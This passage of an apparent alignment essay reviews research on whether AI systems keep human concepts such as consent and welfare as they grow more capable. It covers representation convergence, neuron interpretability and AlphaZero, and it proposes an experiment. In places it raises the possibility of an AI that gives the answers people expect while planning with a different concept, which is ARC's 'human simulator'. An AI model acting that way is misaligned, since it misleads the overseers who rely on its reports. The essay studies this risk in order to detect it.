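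This second result is that training may produce the wrong AI, not that it will. It also assumes that the training method does not favour any AI over others that perform equally well. Real training methods do favour some, but ARC's point about simplicity suggests that they could favour the wrong ones. The theorem does not rule out methods that examine the inside of an AI as well as its answers, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback during training.

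Friedl and colleagues assume throughout that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. An AI could therefore share every human concept and still learn to say what people believe. If it doesn't share them, honesty becomes harder to define, because it is unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about something the AI's model doesn't represent. An AI whose model contained nothing corresponding to welfare could honestly describe Ana's brain, habits and test results, but it would have no belief about whether she was well.

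## Whether capable AI systems keep concepts close to ours

Researchers can partly measure whether real systems drift from human concepts as they become more capable. They compare models with one another, give models and people the same questions, and try to work out what single units inside a model respond to. Most of this work concerns objects, such as dogs, cars and banjos. Much less concerns emotions and living things, and those results are less reassuring for anyone designing an AI to look after Ana.

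### Agreement between models

A neural network represents each input as a long list of numbers. Inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists, so we can picture the lists as points on a map. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their maps converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learned from pictures and another from text.

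One test compares a vision model's map with a language model's map, using photos paired with captions. For a photo of a dog on a beach, a researcher finds the ten photos nearest to it on the vision model's map and the ten captions nearest to its caption on the language model's map, then counts how many pairs appear in both lists. With 1,024 pairs, two unrelated maps would share about 1 per cent of their neighbours by chance. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the distances within the two maps. Both scores tend to be higher for more capable language models.

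Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that much of the rise in CKA is spurious. Larger models use longer lists of numbers, which raises the score even if two maps have nothing to do with each other. They also have more layers, so a researcher who reports the best match between any two layers has more chances of a lucky one. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs, so that the dog might get the caption for a bridge, and recalculated the score many times. If s is the real score, τ is a threshold that the shuffled scores rarely exceed, and a perfect match scores 1, then the corrected score is

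(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if that is negative. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large one scores 0.52 with a threshold of 0.40. The raw score has gone up, but both corrected scores are 0.2.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation between shared neighbours and capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models' representations increasingly match in which things are close together, but not in how far apart things are.

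The second half of that conclusion may be premature. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the correction can itself remove a trend when applied to the best match over all layers. In one family of language models, it turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85, and they could predict the drop from features of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers, the corrected score still rose with the size of the language model. They regard convergence of whole maps as an open question.

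Agreement about neighbours also depends on how fine the similarities are. According to Shi and colleagues, another 2026 study, *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the overlap collapses on much larger sets of examples if researchers still count only ten neighbours. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to scale. Among a thousand photos, the ten nearest to the dog on the beach might be other dogs outdoors, while among a million they might all show the same breed in the same light. The models agree more about the broader similarity than the finer one. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) looks for agreement on a larger scale by comparing the shortest network of links that joins every example. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links two models share connect an example to its single nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats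 the local one.

Coarse agreement would be enough for Ana's AI to tell a patient from a chair, but it might not be enough to tell consent from reluctant compliance. Two models could both place "Ana is resting" next to "Ana is asleep" and still draw the line between being well and being ill in different places. An overlap score therefore doesn't establish that any particular concept has carried over, whereas the natural latents theorem gives conditions under which a concept in one model must be expressible in another.

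Some of the similarity between models doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Untrained models with random parameters had an average similarity (CKA) of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. The paper concludes that the remaining similarity comes from shared design and data, and isn't evidence of a common model of reality. It also found that trained models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

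That is a useful warning about raw scores, but the scores don't fully support the conclusion. Training could remove similarity that came from the design and add similarity that came from the world, and a single score can't separate the two effects. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", though it finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends studying how a system uses a representation in its tasks, because two representations may resemble each other by chance, and their resemblance doesn't settle what either one is about.

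### Comparing models with people

Even if all capable models agreed with one another, their shared concepts might be unlike ours. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested this for everyday objects. They asked each of 77 openly available models 35,000 questions about 128 objects, such as whether a lion is more similar to a banjo or to a car. They built a similarity map from each model's answers, then rotated, shifted and rescaled it to fit a human map as closely as possible before comparing the two. The human map was based on 4.7 million judgments by 12,340 people.

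Model size, which ranged from 100 million to 42 billion parameters, had little influence on the fit. Instruction tuning, extra training on how to follow requests, had one of the largest effects. Part of that effect may arise because untuned models are worse at answering in the form asked for. But if the rest reflects a real difference in concepts, then human-like concepts depend on choices that developers make after a model has learned most of what it knows about the world, and that they could make differently.

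A study of words in stories bears more directly on concepts of persons. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, had 20 people and five language models rate 766 Mandarin words on ten dimensions, including emotion, animacy (roughly, how alive something is) and socialness. The models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, are all now old. The researchers also scanned the brains of a speaker telling eight stories and of 22 people listening to the recordings. They then tested how well the ratings explained the way the listeners' brain activity followed the speaker's.

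Overall, every model's ratings explained this about as well as the human ratings did, and larger models resembled people more. The trend was not the same for every dimension:

| Dimension | Did larger models' ratings match people's better? | Did their ratings overlap more with people's in explaining brain activity? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | No clear trend | No clear trend |
| Animacy | No clear trend | Yes |
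| Causality | Yes | No clear trend |
| The other seven, including socialness | Yes | Yes |

Emotion also had the lowest overlap of the ten dimensions in the brain measure, so its flat trend can't be explained by the models already being close to people. Animacy is harder to interpret because its overlap rose with model size, but it lay furthest from its position in the human data when Hong and colleagues arranged the dimensions on a map. They name animacy, emotion and socialness as the three largest divergences, and suggest that people learn these partly through bodies and social lives that the models lack.

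This is the most relevant result about people's concepts for Ana's AI, but it is modest. Rating the word "grief" is very different from judging whether a particular woman is grieving. Five models are also too few to establish how size affects similarity. Hong and colleagues used outside estimates to rank the models by size, and newer models differ from older ones in their data and tuning as well as their size. That could explain why similarity rose with size in this study but hardly at all in the one by Studdiford and colleagues, which compared many more models and tried to separate these influences.

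Smaller comparisons point to other gaps. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) tentatively suggests that people sometimes group words by association, putting "cat" with "meow", while language models more often group them by type, putting "cat" with "rat". In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), models resembled people fairly well on sarcasm and recent slang, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.75, but people resembled one another more. Comparing people with one another is useful because a model that disagrees with someone about a word may disagree no more than other people do.

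None of these studies found that language models become less like people as they improve, but there is some evidence that vision models do. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that image-recognition networks at first became more like primate vision as they improved. As their accuracy approached or passed the human level, the resemblance levelled off and on some measures declined. An AI can therefore become better than people at a task while becoming less like them in how it does it. Nobody knows whether the same happens with judgments about welfare, partly because there is no agreed measure of superhuman accuracy for them.

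### What single neurons respond to

The studies so far treat a model mostly as a whole. Other researchers look at its neurons, the small units that each compute one number from their inputs. For years, many believed that most neurons were polysemantic, each responding to several unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

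In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats each sign separately. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of these signs had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Many jobs that seemed unrelated had grown from one another. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

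Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak a response can be and still count. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give firmer numbers for a different Qwen model. They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activity in the model's specialised sub-networks at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given the description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text 95 per cent of the time.

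Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had shown in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe a model's workings about as compactly with neurons as with sparse autoencoders, which are separate models trained to split a network's activity into more readable parts.

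Critics mostly dispute how useful this is. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each piece of text it processed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. There could therefore be too many neurons to read even if each one is readable. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' workings.

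A readable neuron may also have a function that no human concept matches. Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both share. That is a single function and easy to describe, but nobody classifies things by whether they have that V shape. One of Shone and Dunlap's neurons promotes the name "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is clear, but it doesn't distinguish a person from software.

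The descriptions are also least reliable for weak responses, where Ana would most need them. Tigges and colleagues found that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more precisely they can describe it. In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If a model had a neuron for consent, its strongest responses might all be to signed forms and clear agreement, while a patient who nods without understanding might produce a weak response that the description leaves out.

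There is some direct evidence about person-level concepts inside models, but not much. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, published in April 2026 on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also showed that they causally influence what the model writes, so they aren't just unused traces of its training data. But a concept can influence a model's output without covering the same cases as ours, and emotions are only part of what makes someone's life go well.

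### Concepts that people didn't have

All the language models above learned from human writing, but AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. It became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its internals for concepts that human players lacked.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. Schut and colleagues searched for candidate concepts in the form of patterns of internal activity that were stronger along the continuations it preferred than along those it rejected. They kept a candidate only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts and studied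 AlphaZero's choices, and all four did better on new positions of the same kinds.

The study tested only four players, and practice may explain some of their gain. Still, it is good evidence that a system can surpass people partly through concepts they don't have, and that people can learn some of these without anyone putting them into words. It is unclear how many of these concepts are beyond people, because the researchers had discarded the candidates that the weaker version of AlphaZero failed to learn. Thomas McGrath and colleagues had reported in 2022 that AlphaZero also represents many familiar ideas from human chess, such as the balance of pieces and the safety of the king, so the new concepts hadn't replaced the old ones. If the same is true of an AI that studies medicine, it could acquire concepts of health that no doctor has while keeping the ordinary one.

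But king safety was a useful concept for AlphaZero to keep because the rules of chess make it matter in every game, while no law of physics or chemistry makes consent matter in the same way.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that people and machines conceptualise the world differently, so using our existing words for a machine's concepts risks misunderstanding. They propose inventing new words for human concepts that we want to teach machines and for machine concepts that we want to learn. As a demonstration, they taught a language model a new word that controls the length of its answers.

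This is sensible advice for Ana's doctors. If her AI reports that she is "well", they may assume it means what they would mean by the word. A new word would at least remind them to check. But it would not make the AI's concept the right one to aim at. If the AI's goal used the machine concept, a new word would only make it easier to see that this concept had replaced ours.

### A world that people photographed and described

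A more general objection applies to nearly all the evidence for convergence. Vision models learn from photos that people thought worth taking, with cameras built to record what human eyes can see, and language models learn from what people thought worth writing. A vision model and a language model that learn about cars are both learning from human dealings with cars, so we should expect their representations to agree whether or not there is one correct way to divide up nature. On this view, the models are converging on the world at human scale, not on the world as such. A system that learned only from simulations of quantum physics or protein folding might settle on concepts with no counterpart in ordinary speech.

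Someone who believes in convergence could reply that these training sets are just narrow, and that a system trained on every kind of data would arrive at one picture containing all the others. Perhaps it would, but scientists collect even their most exotic data with instruments they designed around existing theories. More data might also produce a patchwork instead of a single picture, because physics uses very different concepts at different scales and the mathematics that connects them is often far from smooth.

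The objection is strong against the claim that all intelligent systems must end up with our concepts. It is much weaker against the case for anchoring, which doesn't depend on systems converging on the world as such. Persons, consent and welfare belong to the human-scale world, so Ana's designers would want a model that has converged on that world. But they lose the guarantee that AI systems will keep these concepts. If systems keep human concepts because they learn from human data, they may lose them when developers change the data, for example by training a system mainly on its own experiments. The pressure to compress that Ngo discusses would then no longer favour the concept of a person, unless the system still had to predict what people do.

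### The missing experiment

An ontological shift is a change within one system, whereas most of these studies compare different models or examine one model at one time. Cammarata did watch single neurons change during training, but the neuron that went from responding to "iy" to responding to "do it yourself" had nothing to do with persons. None of these studies follows a person-level concept through an ontological shift while the system's grasp of the underlying science improves.

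A basic test seems feasible. Researchers could give a language model several hundred cases about consent, manipulation and welfare, many of them borderline, and record its verdicts. They could then train one copy on neuroscience and pharmacology until it predicted the effects of drugs and injuries much better, and train a second copy on the same amount of unrelated text, such as maritime law. Both copies would judge the cases again. If the first changed its verdict on 12 cases in 100 and the second on 9, the science could explain only about 3 changes per 100 cases.

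The cases would have to state all the relevant medical facts. Otherwise a changed verdict might be a correction, as when Ana's AI learned about her thyroid and stopped calling her lazy. Researchers would also need a panel of people to judge the same cases, since a model that switches sides on a question people disagree about may still be using our concept.

Stable verdicts would not be enough to show that the model had kept the concept, because it could keep giving the answers people expect while planning with a different one, much as ARC's human simulator reports what people believe. Researchers would also have to find the internal activity behind the original verdicts, alter it in the retrained copy, and see whether the copy's plans for a patient changed as well as its answers. The emotion study suggests that such interventions are possible for at least some concepts.

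Even then, a language model is an easy case, because it probably still needs the concept of a person to predict human writing. A harder test would be to study a system that began with human text and then learned for a long time only from laboratory data, with no further reward for predicting what people would say.
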